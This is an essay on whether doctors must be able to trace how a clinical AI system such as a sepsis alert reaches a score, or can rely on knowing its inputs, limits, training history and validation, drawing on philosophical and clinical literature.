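# Whether clinicians need to see how a medical AI system works, or can rely on its inputs, limits and training history

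## What a clinician can be shown about an AI system

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that use a patient's data to give a clinician advice, such as a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a suggested dose. Developers build many newer systems with machine learning, fitting a statistical model to the records of past patients instead of writing the rules that lead from data to advice. The model may combine so many numbers in so many ways that even its developers cannot explain in medical terms why one patient scored high and another low. Some people hold that a doctor acting on the advice must be able to see how it arose, while others hold that she can use the system responsibly if she knows what goes into it, where it works, and how its developers made and tested it.

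Sepsis is a dysregulated reaction to infection. It kills quickly and is hard to recognise early because its signs overlap with those of other illnesses. A hypothetical hospital runs a sepsis alert on every adult in its emergency department and general wards. The software takes each patient's vital signs, laboratory values and age from the electronic record and returns a risk score between 0 and 100. If the score is 60 or above, a flag appears in the chart. A 71-year-old woman comes in confused and coughing, and soon after her blood results arrive, her score is 74.

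Products similar to this alert are on the market. In April 2024 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a test that a doctor orders for a patient who already seems likely to have sepsis (FDA, 2024). In April 2026 it cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which works more like the invented alert (FDA, 2026). The device uses laboratory results, vital signs, medications and the patient's complaint on arrival, as Healthcare Dive reported, and puts a flag such as "sepsis risk high" into the record. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, the company claims that no earlier FDA-cleared AI device could detect sepsis before a clinician suspected it.

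### Levels of visibility

| Term | Meaning | What the doctor would see for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The patient data the system receives for one case | Heart rate 112, temperature 38.4 °C, lactate 2.6 mmol/L, age 71 and the remaining values, with the time of each measurement |
| Processing | The steps by which the model turns an input into an output | The calculation that led from those values to 74, or a summary of it |
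| Output | What the system returns for one case | The score of 74 and the flag |
| Boundary conditions | The patients, settings, equipment and uses for which the system is valid, and any hard limits on what it may do | Adults in the emergency department and general wards only; no automatic treatment orders |
| Training history | The data, labels, period, sites and later updates from which developers made the model | Which hospitals' records, from which years, and who decided which of those patients had sepsis |
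| Validation | Testing on patients not used in training, to measure accuracy or effect on care | How many septic patients the alert caught at other hospitals, and whether fewer patients died |

A doctor who knows which inputs a system can use may still not know which ones went into a particular patient's score. The Sepsis ImmunoScore uses up to 22 values, twelve required and ten optional, including lactate, according to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026). The general list is still useful because it can show whether a system's inputs include clinicians' own actions. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* explains that Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system at Duke University's hospital, includes actions such as giving antibiotics or measuring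 lactate. A high score from such a system may partly reflect a colleague's suspicion, and a doctor unaware of this could count that suspicion twice. The ImmunoScore's developers deliberately left such interventions out.

How much of the processing a doctor could see depends on the kind of model. If the alert were a points scale, with one point for a fast heart rate, two for a raised lactate and so on, she could redo the sum on paper. That would be an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives decision trees and linear regression as examples. The ImmunoScore is a random forest, which pools the answers of many decision trees. Each tree is easy to read, but nobody at a bedside could read all of them. The doctor gets a results screen with the patient's risk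 and the measurements that weighed most heavily in it. Such a display is a post hoc explanation, an account that a separate method produces after the output.

Training history includes the labels, which are the answers the developers used to fit the model. Labelling sepsis takes judgement, because no single test settles who has it. A person or program has to apply a definition to old records, and any mistakes carry over into the model. Validation has the same problem. Watson and colleagues, eight of whose 21 authors work for the manufacturer, tested the ImmunoScore on 6,027 hospital encounters with patients whose data had not been used to train it. They identified sepsis by an automated rule, and they acknowledge that a careful reading of the charts might have classified some patients differently. Their study measured only accuracy, and they write that a prospective study is still needed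 to find out whether patients fare better when doctors use the score.

### Two senses of boundary conditions

The phrase "boundary conditions" covers facts about where a system works and rules about what it may do.

Sepsis Watch is designed for adults from emergency triage until discharge, death or admission to intensive care. Its developers did not train it to detect sepsis in intensive care itself. Unless someone has built in a block, the software could still return a score for an intensive-care patient. That score would look like any other, so the doctor would have to know about the limit to discount it.

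Some limits on an AI system are rules that people set. The FDA requires the ImmunoScore's labelling to state that doctors should not use the output as their sole basis for determining sepsis, and that the device is not for monitoring a patient's response to treatment. These rules apply to the device's users, but engineers can also build rules into a machine. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians about brain stimulators that adjust their own settings, and several wanted hard safety limits that no output could exceed. Such a limit restricts the output no matter how wrong the model is, which a statement about validity cannot do.

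In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) drew up a one-page "Model Facts" label for a sepsis model, laid out like the product information for a drug. It includes warnings against using the model in settings where it hasn't been evaluated, using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and using it to assign treatment automatically. The idea came from a meeting about another model, which predicted at admission whether a patient would die in hospital. The team had agreed to use that model to prompt early conversations about goals of care and palliative care. Then someone asked whether it could also help decide who went to intensive care. The model had performed well on past data, at outside hospitals and in live use, but those results didn't show whether it was suitable for that decision.

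### Where the disagreement lies

In ordinary decision support, both sides expect the clinician to see the output, here the score of 74, and want the clinician to know the inputs. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than a phrase like "access to inputs, processing and outputs" suggests. They disagree about whether the clinician also needs to be able to trace how the system got from this woman's values to her score.

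Clinicians may not see even the output of an AI system that acts automatically. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) sets aside systems that control the body with no human decision in between, such as automatic insulin delivery and closed-loop neural interfaces. The output of these systems is a change of dose or current, and the next change may come before anyone has looked at the last. The clinician may see only a summary at the next appointment, or nothing unless something goes wrong.

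"Understanding the system" can mean knowing how it works in general or knowing how it reached an individual recommendation. *Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding* (Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of 15 German medical students, uses the word in both senses. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between "global" explanations of a model and "local" explanations of one prediction. Training history and boundary conditions belong to general understanding, while tracing concerns a single case. A doctor can have either kind of understanding without the other. She may know that the alert is a random forest in which a higher lactate usually raises the score, but not know why a patient with a normal lactate scored 74. Or she may read on the screen that breathing rate and age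 raised this score, but know nothing about the hospitals whose records were used to train the model.

### What the bedside doctor needs, and what others need

Even if someone should examine a model's processing, it need not be the doctor on the ward. Abgrall and colleagues observe that engineers want to see the inner workings for tasks such as debugging, while clinicians care more about whether the output makes clinical sense. Regulators examine a great deal that never reaches a ward. According to Petersen and colleagues, they scrutinize the training data, the training procedure and the final model. For sepsis software of the ImmunoScore's type, the FDA requires tests of how the output responds when inputs change slightly or are missing, and a plan for detecting changes in performance once the device is in use.

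The FDA requires less of the labelling, which does reach users. The manufacturer must describe the inputs and outputs and how to interpret them, summarise the development and validation data, name the patient groups for whom performance may differ, and list situations in which the device may underperform. These requirements do not include an explanation of how the device produced an individual score.

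Hospitals need to check a model themselves, since one that performed well elsewhere may not do so on their patients. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke's innovation institute validates models on past and then on current patients before clinicians rely on them, and how a committee of administrators, physicians and nurses monitored the effectiveness of Sepsis Watch. A doctor on a night shift can't do any of this herself, but she can benefit from knowing that someone did.

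McCoy, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *What do medical students actually need to know about artificial intelligence?*, compare AI with magnetic resonance imaging. A physician can order a scan without knowing the physics of particle spin, but she needs to know when a scan is appropriate, how to read the result, what can make it misleading, and how to explain it to others. McCoy and colleagues expect that explanation to cover the processes underlying the result, and they make no exception for opaque models. The comparison does not settle how much explanation a patient could reasonably want, or whether general knowledge of the system would satisfy her.

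### Accuracy and reliance

Three measures of accuracy are very common. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, and it matters most to a doctor looking at a flag.

Watson and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 71% at one of the ImmunoScore's thresholds, in a study where about 35% of the patients had sepsis. If the invented alert were equally accurate, then among 1,000 such patients it would flag 271 of the 352 with sepsis and miss 81. It would also wrongly flag 188 of the 648 without sepsis. Of its 459 flags, 271 would be correct, a positive predictive value of 59%.

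Now run the same alert on everybody in the hospital, and suppose that only 2% have sepsis. It catches about 15 of the 20 septic patients in a thousand and wrongly flags about 284 others, so that only one flag in twenty is correct. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Both calculations use the same model, which is one reason a doctor cannot interpret a flag without knowing which patients the hospital runs the alert on. The same effect appears in real systems. Watson and colleagues cite a continuously running sepsis alert with a positive predictive value below 12%. Another model they cite had 98% specificity but caught only 26% of cases, so high specificity alone is not enough either.

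Instead of these, researchers often report a single figure, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The ImmunoScore's AUC for sepsis was 0.82. Sendak and colleagues consider the measure useless to a clinician who has just received an alert, because it doesn't help her decide what to do.

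Reliance is how a clinician uses a system's output, which is distinct from the system's accuracy. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following a wrong output, as when a doctor starts antibiotics because of a flag but the patient's racing heart and raised lactate come from a seizure. Under-reliance means rejecting a right one, as when she dismisses the flag on the 71-year-old as another false alarm and the woman does have sepsis. The absence of a flag is also an output, so anyone reassured by it in one of the 81 missed cases has over-relied too.

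The alert has a positive predictive value of 59%, so a doctor who accepts every flag will be wrong about four times in ten, and one who ignores every flag will be wrong about six times in ten. Doctors need some way to tell correct flags from false ones, and the debate over whether they need to see how the system works is largely about what would help them do this.

### The two positions

The full-visibility position is that clinicians need access to a system's inputs, processing and outputs. On this view, the doctor should be able to trace how the 71-year-old's values produced a score of 74 before acting on it.

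Under the limited-visibility position, clinicians can use an AI system appropriately if they know its inputs, boundary conditions and training history. On this view, the doctor may act on the alert's 74 without tracing how the system produced it, provided she knows which values went in, which patients and purposes the alert is valid for, and how its developers trained and tested it.

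## The case for seeing inputs, processing and outputs

People who want clinicians to see a system's processing usually accept that an opaque system can be accurate. They argue that a doctor needs more than accuracy when she has to give a patient reasons for a decision, or judge whether a particular output is wrong.

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) compares two views about "black-box" systems, in which people cannot follow how inputs lead to outputs. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using such a system's output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she also has a post hoc explanation that helps her understand why the system produced that output. The views conflict when a system has passed every test but comes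 with no explanation.

Holm's Explanation View requires less than full visibility. A post hoc explanation only approximates the model's processing, so a doctor could have one and still be unable to trace how the 71-year-old's values became a score of 74. If Holm is right, doctors need some account of why an output arose, but this alone doesn't show that they need to see the calculation.

### Holm's argument from shared decisions

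Holm starts from two widely accepted ideals, evidence-based medicine and shared decision-making. His argument has five steps:

1. Evidence-based medicine requires a clinician to combine the best available research with her own expertise and the patient's values. Her expertise includes interpreting the evidence and working out how it applies to this patient.
2. Respect for the patient's values calls for shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient discuss the options using the same information until the patient has an informed preference.
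3. To form an informed preference about a recommended treatment, the patient needs to know the reasons for the recommendation.
4. Validation shows how reliable a system is, but it supplies no reasons for a particular recommendation.
5. So validation alone does not justify a clinician in relying on an opaque recommendation when she and the patient are deciding together.

Holm limits this conclusion to decisions where the ideal of shared decision-making applies. Elsewhere, he allows that a doctor may sometimes defer to a system just because tests have shown it to be accurate. The ideal probably doesn't apply to the sepsis alert. The 71-year-old is confused and could deteriorate within hours, so her doctor is unlikely to discuss the score with her before taking blood cultures. By contrast, a woman choosing between operations for cancer has time to ask questions, and she will live with the result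 for years.

Holm also argues that clinicians are responsible for fitting an output into a fuller picture of the patient, and should therefore have the means to justify relying on it. He points out that no output can settle what to do, because the right choice also depends on what the patient cares about. In his example, a patient called Hannah might reject a treatment because it would end an activity that matters greatly to her. But the choice would still depend on her values even if her doctor could follow every step of the calculation. This is a good reason to leave the decision with Hannah and her doctor, but it has little bearing on whether anyone should explain the model to them.

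The step most open to dispute is the claim that an informed preference requires reasons for the recommendation. Holm supports it with a case from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*.

### A recommendation to remove both breasts

Bjerring and Busch assume AI systems will eventually outperform the best doctors in some areas of medicine. A general practitioner who is unsure about a scan should normally adopt the opinion of an expert in reading scans. By the same reasoning, they argue, a doctor should normally follow a system that is more accurate and knowledgeable than any expert. But if the system is opaque, she will give her patients advice she can't explain.

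Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary. A deep learning network trained on the electronic records of millions of patients puts her risk of developing an aggressive type of breast cancer at 92%. The network relies on hundreds of variables, in combinations that surprise medical researchers and that none of them can explain. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can say that the system is very accurate and that it analysed data on many people who resemble her. Bjerring and Busch doubt that most people would find this answer even minimally informative.

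In a second version of the case, the network also ranks treatments by their likelihood of success, rating surgical removal of both breasts high and chemotherapy and hormonal treatment low. The doctor can tell Mary the options, their ranking and their side effects, but not why surgery rated so high or why hormonal treatment, which Mary would prefer, rated so low. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary lacks information she needs to make an informed and rational choice.

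Mary may not need to know the reasons behind the probabilities. If they are sound, she can already weigh the loss of her breasts against a better chance of survival. But knowing the reasons would help her notice when a probability does not fit her. Suppose the hormonal treatment scored badly because women who lived far from a hospital often stopped taking it. Mary also lives far away, but she is sure she would keep taking it. If she knew why the score was low, she could tell her doctor that the estimate was probably too pessimistic for her.

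Mary might also want to know which outcome the system was designed to improve. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) warns that a system designed to maximise survival may not suit a patient who cares more about reducing suffering. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) raises a similar concern about a model that recommends chemotherapy to prolong life at the expense of its quality. Both papers treat this as a reason to avoid opaque models. But developers choose which outcome a model predicts when they choose its labels, so a doctor can learn this from the training history without seeing the processing.

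Bjerring and Busch admit that Mary's case is extreme and that many medical systems will be less opaque. They imagine a network that relies on a mixture of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, to show how strange the basis for its outputs could be. The Sepsis ImmunoScore uses at most 22 values, and a doctor would know how to interpret a raised lactate. The more familiar a system's inputs are, the less it resembles the one in Mary's case.

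Bjerring has since defended a prominent role for AI elsewhere in breast cancer care. In *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, Jensen and Bjerring (2026) describe how Danish screening programmes increasingly use AI as the first reader of mammograms. Its assessment carries the same weight as a radiologist's, and the human second reader cannot overrule it alone. They argue that this can be ethically acceptable, partly because radiologists are scarce and there are many images to read. They discuss AI's authority, not its opacity, so this does not retract the argument about Mary. But like Holm's limit, their argument suggests that what doctors and patients can reasonably demand of a system depends on the decision being made.

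### Drugs, colleagues and diagnoses without a known cause

A common reply is that doctors prescribe some drugs even though nobody knows how they work. Bjerring and Busch answer that the doctor still knows who took part in the trials, how researchers tested the drug and how large its effect was, and can use this to answer some of the patient's questions. But a doctor can have the same kind of information about an AI system.

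*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend over time. Chan argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) that opaque AI compromises proper patient care. She says a doctor would need to check whether people of her patient's age or ethnicity were poorly represented in the trials. The reviewers reply that the doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data. They are right, and their reply also answers Bjerring and Busch. Supporters of limited visibility ask for facts about who was studied and how well the treatment worked.

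Bjerring and Busch have a better answer about laboratory tests. A doctor may not know how a blood test works, but somebody does, whereas nobody can explain how Mary's network reached its ranking. People who understand a test can often predict when it will go wrong. For example, a laboratory specialist knows that if red blood cells burst in the tube, the potassium reading will be too high. With an opaque model, people have to discover most such failures by testing. This is a strong argument for having someone understand the model, but that person could work for the developer or the hospital, and Mary's doctor would need only their warning about when the model may fail.

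Other critics compare AI systems with doctors, whose judgements can also be opaque. An experienced nurse or doctor may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and her colleagues often act on it. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel ask in the title of a 2022 article on "relative explainability" whether medical AI should have to meet higher standards than doctors do. The reviewers suspect a double standard. They point out that the literature contains no concerns about consent when a diagnosis is idiopathic, meaning that the cause is unknown, or when a doctor reaches it by excluding the alternatives. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They also compare opaque AI with clinical guidelines, in which about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

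These comparisons confuse two explanations a patient might want, one of what causes her illness and one of how her doctor reached a conclusion about it. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion may not know the cause, but she can list the conditions she considered and the tests that ruled them out. Mary's doctor cannot give such an account of the network's ranking.

A colleague's hunch is a closer match for an opaque system. Bjerring and Busch quote the view that people, unlike opaque systems, can in principle give their reasons when asked. But a colleague may construct those reasons afterwards, and they may be no more accurate than a post hoc explanation of a model. Hunches also seldom have a measured error rate, whereas a validated system does. So opponents of opaque AI who demand a true account of how each judgement arose are asking for something that people often can't provide either.

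However, a doctor can ask a colleague whether he noticed that the patient takes steroids, and he may then change his mind. Quinn and colleagues stress the value of such exchanges, because experts disagree and medical advice improves when others can question and criticise it. A system that returns only a number doesn't allow this. The comparison with human judgement therefore doesn't answer one argument for explanation, that a doctor should be able to question a recommendation before she passes it on.

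### Would an explanation give Mary a medical reason?

Suppose the developers add a display to Mary's system that shows her that her tumour size and age contributed most to surgery being ranked first. She still doesn't know why surgery should work better than hormones for a tumour like hers.

Even Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), who argue for explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that explanation techniques describe a model's behaviour and are generally not evidence about the effects of treatment. A technique could reveal causes only if the model represented them. Bjerring and Busch doubt that a post hoc interpretation would help much in a case like Mary's, because it might amount to a statement that 1,237 variables with certain values produced a certain risk.

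Holm's argument is the most damaging objection to the Explanation View. A patient, Mary, needs reasons for a treatment, but a post hoc explanation gives her facts about a piece of software. Full visibility wouldn't solve the problem, because a doctor who traced the entire calculation would still learn only about the software. To explain why surgery might be better for Mary, the doctor would need to know about the disease and the treatments, from trials or from biology.

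The reviewers turn this into a dilemma. Either the doctor has other grounds for choosing a treatment and can explain those to the patient, or she has none and could not assess the system's explanation anyway. Both halves have exceptions. If the doctor has reasons to prefer hormonal treatment but the system ranks surgery first, her reasons don't justify the operation. And a doctor with no opinion about the best treatment could still notice that the ranking depended heavily on a test result that someone had entered wrongly.

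Mary's doctor could honestly tell her that the evidence the doctor knows points to hormonal treatment, but that the system ranks surgery higher and has a better record than doctors do. She could add that nobody can explain why the system disagrees. Mary could then accept the recommendation, refuse it or ask for a second opinion. Many people might find this acceptable. The reviewers cite a study of two citizens' juries as evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones, but that preference does not show that Mary's own consent would be informed. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation, combined with other measures, can provide the kind of explainability that patients need to decide for themselves.

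Amann and colleagues take the stricter view that physicians cannot properly inform patients about an opaque system. Yet they set a modest minimum for consent, which is that a physician should be able to explain what the system takes as input, what it does, what it produces and how it learned from examples. This is close to the limited-visibility position, except that it includes a general description of what the system does.

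The argument from consent therefore holds, but in a weaker form than Holm gives it. Before recommending a life-changing treatment, a doctor should have medical grounds that she can discuss with the patient, and she should tell the patient if the system's ranking goes beyond those grounds. She can do both without seeing the model's processing, but she loses the chance to find out whether the ranking rests on something untrue of this patient.

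### Explanation as protection against harm

Amann and colleagues also argue from non-maleficence, the duty not to harm patients. They accept that medicine often relies on treatments whose workings nobody understands, but say doctors should still seek explanations where they are available. Researchers can now identify at least the main features behind many outputs. If developers leave this information out, they knowingly make it harder for a physician to catch cases the system has misclassified.

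The argument depends on distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. Random errors come from noise and recording mistakes and are hard to spot. Systematic errors affect whole groups, such as patients who differ from those in the training data. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors, because a doctor may see that the system has given weight to something that makes no clinical sense.

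They write that general information about which inputs matter may be enough for some uses, but that riskier uses will require an explanation of the individual output. It is not entirely clear how much explanation they require. At one point they accept good performance alone where no explanation is possible, but elsewhere they find it hard to imagine how any black box could serve a patient's best interests. A doctor could use Mary's system under the first statement but not under the second.

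Cinà and colleagues argue that hospitals don't have to choose between explanation and validation. They think every system should be tested thoroughly, and that whether it also needs an explanation is a separate question that depends on the tool. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need one, but a tool that predicts complications may if doctors are supposed to evaluate the reasons behind a predicted risk.

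They think explanations of single outputs work better for some data than for others. When a display highlights part of a scan, the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney she sees there or to something else. Entries in a health record have clearer meanings, so if the display singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, she can consider whether those values make the output sensible. Explanations could also save time and money by letting developers discard a clinically implausible model before testing it on patients in an expensive trial.

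Cinà and colleagues want closer oversight of AI than of other medical interventions because a model can be biased against some groups of patients, become less reliable when its input data change, or rely on correlations that have nothing to do with the disease. They also see a risk in how quickly hospitals can adopt it.

This argument is stronger than the one from consent because the explanation doesn't have to be a medical reason. It only has to help a doctor identify wrong outputs. From validation, she can learn that about four in ten of the invented alert's flags are false, but not whether the flag in front of her is one of them. Whether explanations help in practice has to be tested. The reviewers cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. If explanations don't make them better at this, the duty to avoid harm gives a doctor no reason to insist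 on them.

### Rudin's demand for interpretable models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build models that people can follow instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

According to Holm, Rudin claims that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" because they misrepresent how the model reached its output. Quinn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by arguing that if an explanation captured everything the model did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Holm replies that a simplified account can still explain something, as the ideal gas law does. Doctors using an interpretable model don't need to settle this, because they read the calculation itself.

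Rudin's proposal is therefore the closest match to the full-visibility position. With a points scale for sepsis, the doctor could see where each of the 71-year-old's points came from. She still wouldn't have a medical reason for the score, since the points would show only which measurements were associated with sepsis in past patients. But she could see when a rule was absurd. Quinn and colleagues describe a model for patients with lung infections that assigned a low risk to people with asthma. Those patients had done well because they received intensive treatment, which the model did not take into account. On a points scale, a doctor would see asthma lowering the total and know something was wrong.

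The main objection is that interpretable models may be less accurate. Amann and colleagues write that for many uses, traditional methods such as logistic regression perform worse than neural networks. They report Rudin's view that the apparent trade-off results from poor modelling, but doubt that this explanation holds everywhere. Cinà and colleagues accept that simpler models sometimes do worse, but deny that this is inevitable. They cite a 2015 stroke model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to interpret as the scores doctors already use. Their other example of an accurate simple model predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Rudin worked on both models. These examples show that a simple model can do as well as a complex one on some problems, but they don't show how often this happens.

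The reviewers offer a mathematical argument on the other side. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so:

best accuracy among interpretable models ≤ best accuracy among all models

This is correct, but the inequality still allows the best interpretable model to perform as well as the best model of any kind, just as the tallest person on one street may also be the tallest in the town. Rudin needs only that possibility. The inequality also compares the best models that could exist, while developers can use only the best they can find with limited data. A flexible model may pick up accidental patterns in those data that a simpler one would ignore. The reviewers reply, correctly, that developers can guard against this by testing on data they held back, but such a test may also show that the simpler model is better.

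Any loss of accuracy from using a transparent model therefore has to be measured for each task, by testing both kinds of model on the same patients. If the opaque sepsis alert caught 77% of septic patients and a points scale caught 74%, with equal specificity, the points scale would miss about 11 more of the 352 septic patients among the 1,000 described earlier. The hospital would then have to judge whether doctors who can follow the scale's calculation would make up for those 11 by noticing septic patients it had scored too low. If the two models caught the same number, the hospital would have little reason to choose the opaque one.

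## The case for relying on inputs, boundary conditions and training history

Suppose the opaque sepsis alert catches more septic patients than any points scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that preferring less accurate models puts patients at risk. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence that some other benefit makes up for the missed cases.

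### London on theory and testing

London says people expect experts to explain themselves because experts in fields such as structural engineering can. An engineer knows how strong steel is and how much weight a bridge must carry, so she can explain why a span will stand and work out how a design change would affect it. London thinks medicine seldom allows this because so much about the causes of disease is still unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and researchers still aren't sure how lithium steadies mood.

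Where doctors did have a theory, it sometimes led them to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that they were wrong. Doctors also had a plausible theory for giving women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. London concludes that careful testing is often a better reason to trust a treatment than an account of why it ought to work.

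The failed theories were about disease, whereas a display showing that breathing rate raised a patient's score is not a theory of what causes sepsis. Their failure is a good reason not to demand a biological explanation before using an accurate system, but it doesn't show that doctors are better off without such displays.

London also argues that people who can read what a model learned may mistake an association for a cause, because a model learns which things go together in past records. He mentions a model that associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. Knowing this would not help anyone keep a patient at home, and it might encourage people to use the model to plan care, which nobody had tested it for.

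London also denies that the lung-infection model described earlier made an error about patients with asthma. He argues that its prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, which for asthma meant intensive care. The model would become dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who could do without that care. He proposes restricting a model to the decisions for which tests have shown it to be accurate.

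Developers could write that restriction without inspecting the model, since any model trained on treated patients predicts deaths among treated patients. But they would not learn from it that asthma was the problem. Someone had to notice what the model had learned about asthma, and could then look for other illnesses with the same pattern. The case therefore supports both giving doctors a clear limit and having an engineer examine the model before doctors use it.

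Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build the interpretable system. In the earlier example, the opaque alert flagged 271 of 352 septic patients and the points scale would flag about 260. If doctors acted on half of the opaque alert's correct flags but 60% of the scale's, they would treat about 136 septic patients with the opaque alert and about 156 with the scale. London could reply that the hospital should teach its doctors to trust the better alert. Experiments would be needed to find out whether doctors would learn to trust it, and whether they would then also trust its false flags.

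### Validation and reliable processes

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam share London's priorities. Their article *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) is one of those from which Holm draws the Validation View. According to Holm, they accept that explanations can help developers build fair and reliable systems, but they don't want doctors to use explanations to justify acting on individual outputs. They call instead for thorough validation in as many different populations as possible, to show that patients' outcomes improve and that the system doesn't disproportionately affect marginalised groups.

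This standard is much stricter than a test of accuracy like the Sepsis ImmunoScore study, because accurate alerts may make no difference to patients, for instance if they usually appear after doctors have started antibiotics.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma use a form of reliabilism to argue that a good test record can entitle a doctor to believe a particular score even when nobody can explain how the score arose. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process, as when people trusted their eyesight long before anyone understood the retina.

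*From understanding to justifying* sets out this theory, called computational reliabilism, for AI used to evaluate forensic evidence. An algorithm is reliable if it consistently produces scientifically valid outputs, even if it makes occasional errors. People judge its reliability from indicators such as the methods, standards and practices behind its design, data, use and maintenance. So even on this theory, a doctor has reason to care how developers made a system as well as how it scored in a test.

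Reliabilism has a well-known difficulty called the generality problem. The 71-year-old's score can be described as coming from the alert as used on all hospital patients, or from the alert as used on confused patients over 70. Both descriptions are correct, but the alert may be reliable for hospital patients as a whole and unreliable for confused patients over 70. The doctor needs to know how reliable it is for patients like hers, and she can't learn that from the overall figure.

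### Why a validation result isn't enough

Under the limited-visibility position, a doctor needs to know who took part in the system's tests and what data it uses, which the pure Validation View doesn't require. A test result holds for the kind of patients tested, so she has to decide whether it applies to her patient.

Suppose researchers test the invented alert on 1,000 patients with sepsis and it flags 770 of them, a sensitivity of 77%. Fifty of the patients take beta blockers, which slow the heart. The alert flags only 20 of these 50, because their hearts don't race like those of other septic patients, and 750 of the other 950. The published sensitivity of 77% is correct, but the alert misses most of the patients on beta blockers.

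The researchers could report this group separately if they had enough patients. To measure a sensitivity of about 77% to within ten percentage points either way, with the usual 95% confidence, they would need about 68 septic patients on beta blockers:

n = 1.96² × 0.77 × 0.23 / 0.10² ≈ 68

If one septic patient in twenty takes these drugs, the study must include about 1,360 patients with sepsis. In a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, that means testing the alert on 68,000 people. Pregnancy, dialysis and many other conditions raise the same difficulty, and combinations of them are rarer still, so no validation study could cover them all.

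A doctor who knows the alert's inputs can make up for part of this. She knows that it uses heart rate but not medication, so a low score won't reassure her about a patient on beta blockers. Training history can also help. If the developers trained the alert on records that included no pregnant women, she has reason to doubt its score for a woman whose heart rate is up partly because she is pregnant.

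In the first example, the doctor assumes that a faster heart rate raises the score, which she couldn't learn from a list of inputs. This is a safe guess for a sepsis alert, but she would have no idea how a patient's education or coffee consumption affected the network's ranking of Mary's treatments. The limited-visibility position is therefore most convincing when the inputs are familiar medical measurements. When they aren't, the doctor would also need a modest amount of information about processing, in the form of a general description of how the main inputs affect the output.

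Training history and a list of inputs can't replace validation. Developers can train an alert on records from 50 hospitals and still produce a poor one. Nobody can honestly say where a system is valid until someone has tested it there. So the argument that doctors don't need to see how a system works makes sense only if they have both validation results and the facts needed to apply them.

London's proposals come close to this. He wants regulators to confine each system to specific tasks, much as a drug has approved indications, and developers to find the limits beyond which it stops being accurate. But these proposals are mainly for the institutions that regulate and test systems. If a hospital blocks the sepsis alert in intensive care, doctors there don't have to remember that it isn't valid for their patients. They need to know only the limits that nobody has enforced, such as the one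 for beta blockers.

### Explanations from institutions

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think neither accuracy figures nor explanations of individual outputs give doctors what they need. They propose an "institutional explanation", an account of why a professional should rely on the system in her own practice. The organisations that design and deploy the system would provide this account. They would disclose the assumptions they built in, work with experts and users on how the system should function in practice, and explain how they measure its accuracy and audit it for bias and failures.

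For the sepsis alert, such an account might cover why the hospital set the threshold at 60. Perhaps a lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced more flags than the nurses could respond to. A doctor who knew this would understand that a score of 58 does not rule out sepsis. She couldn't learn the reason for the threshold by tracing the model's calculation, because the hospital chose the threshold after the developers had built the model.

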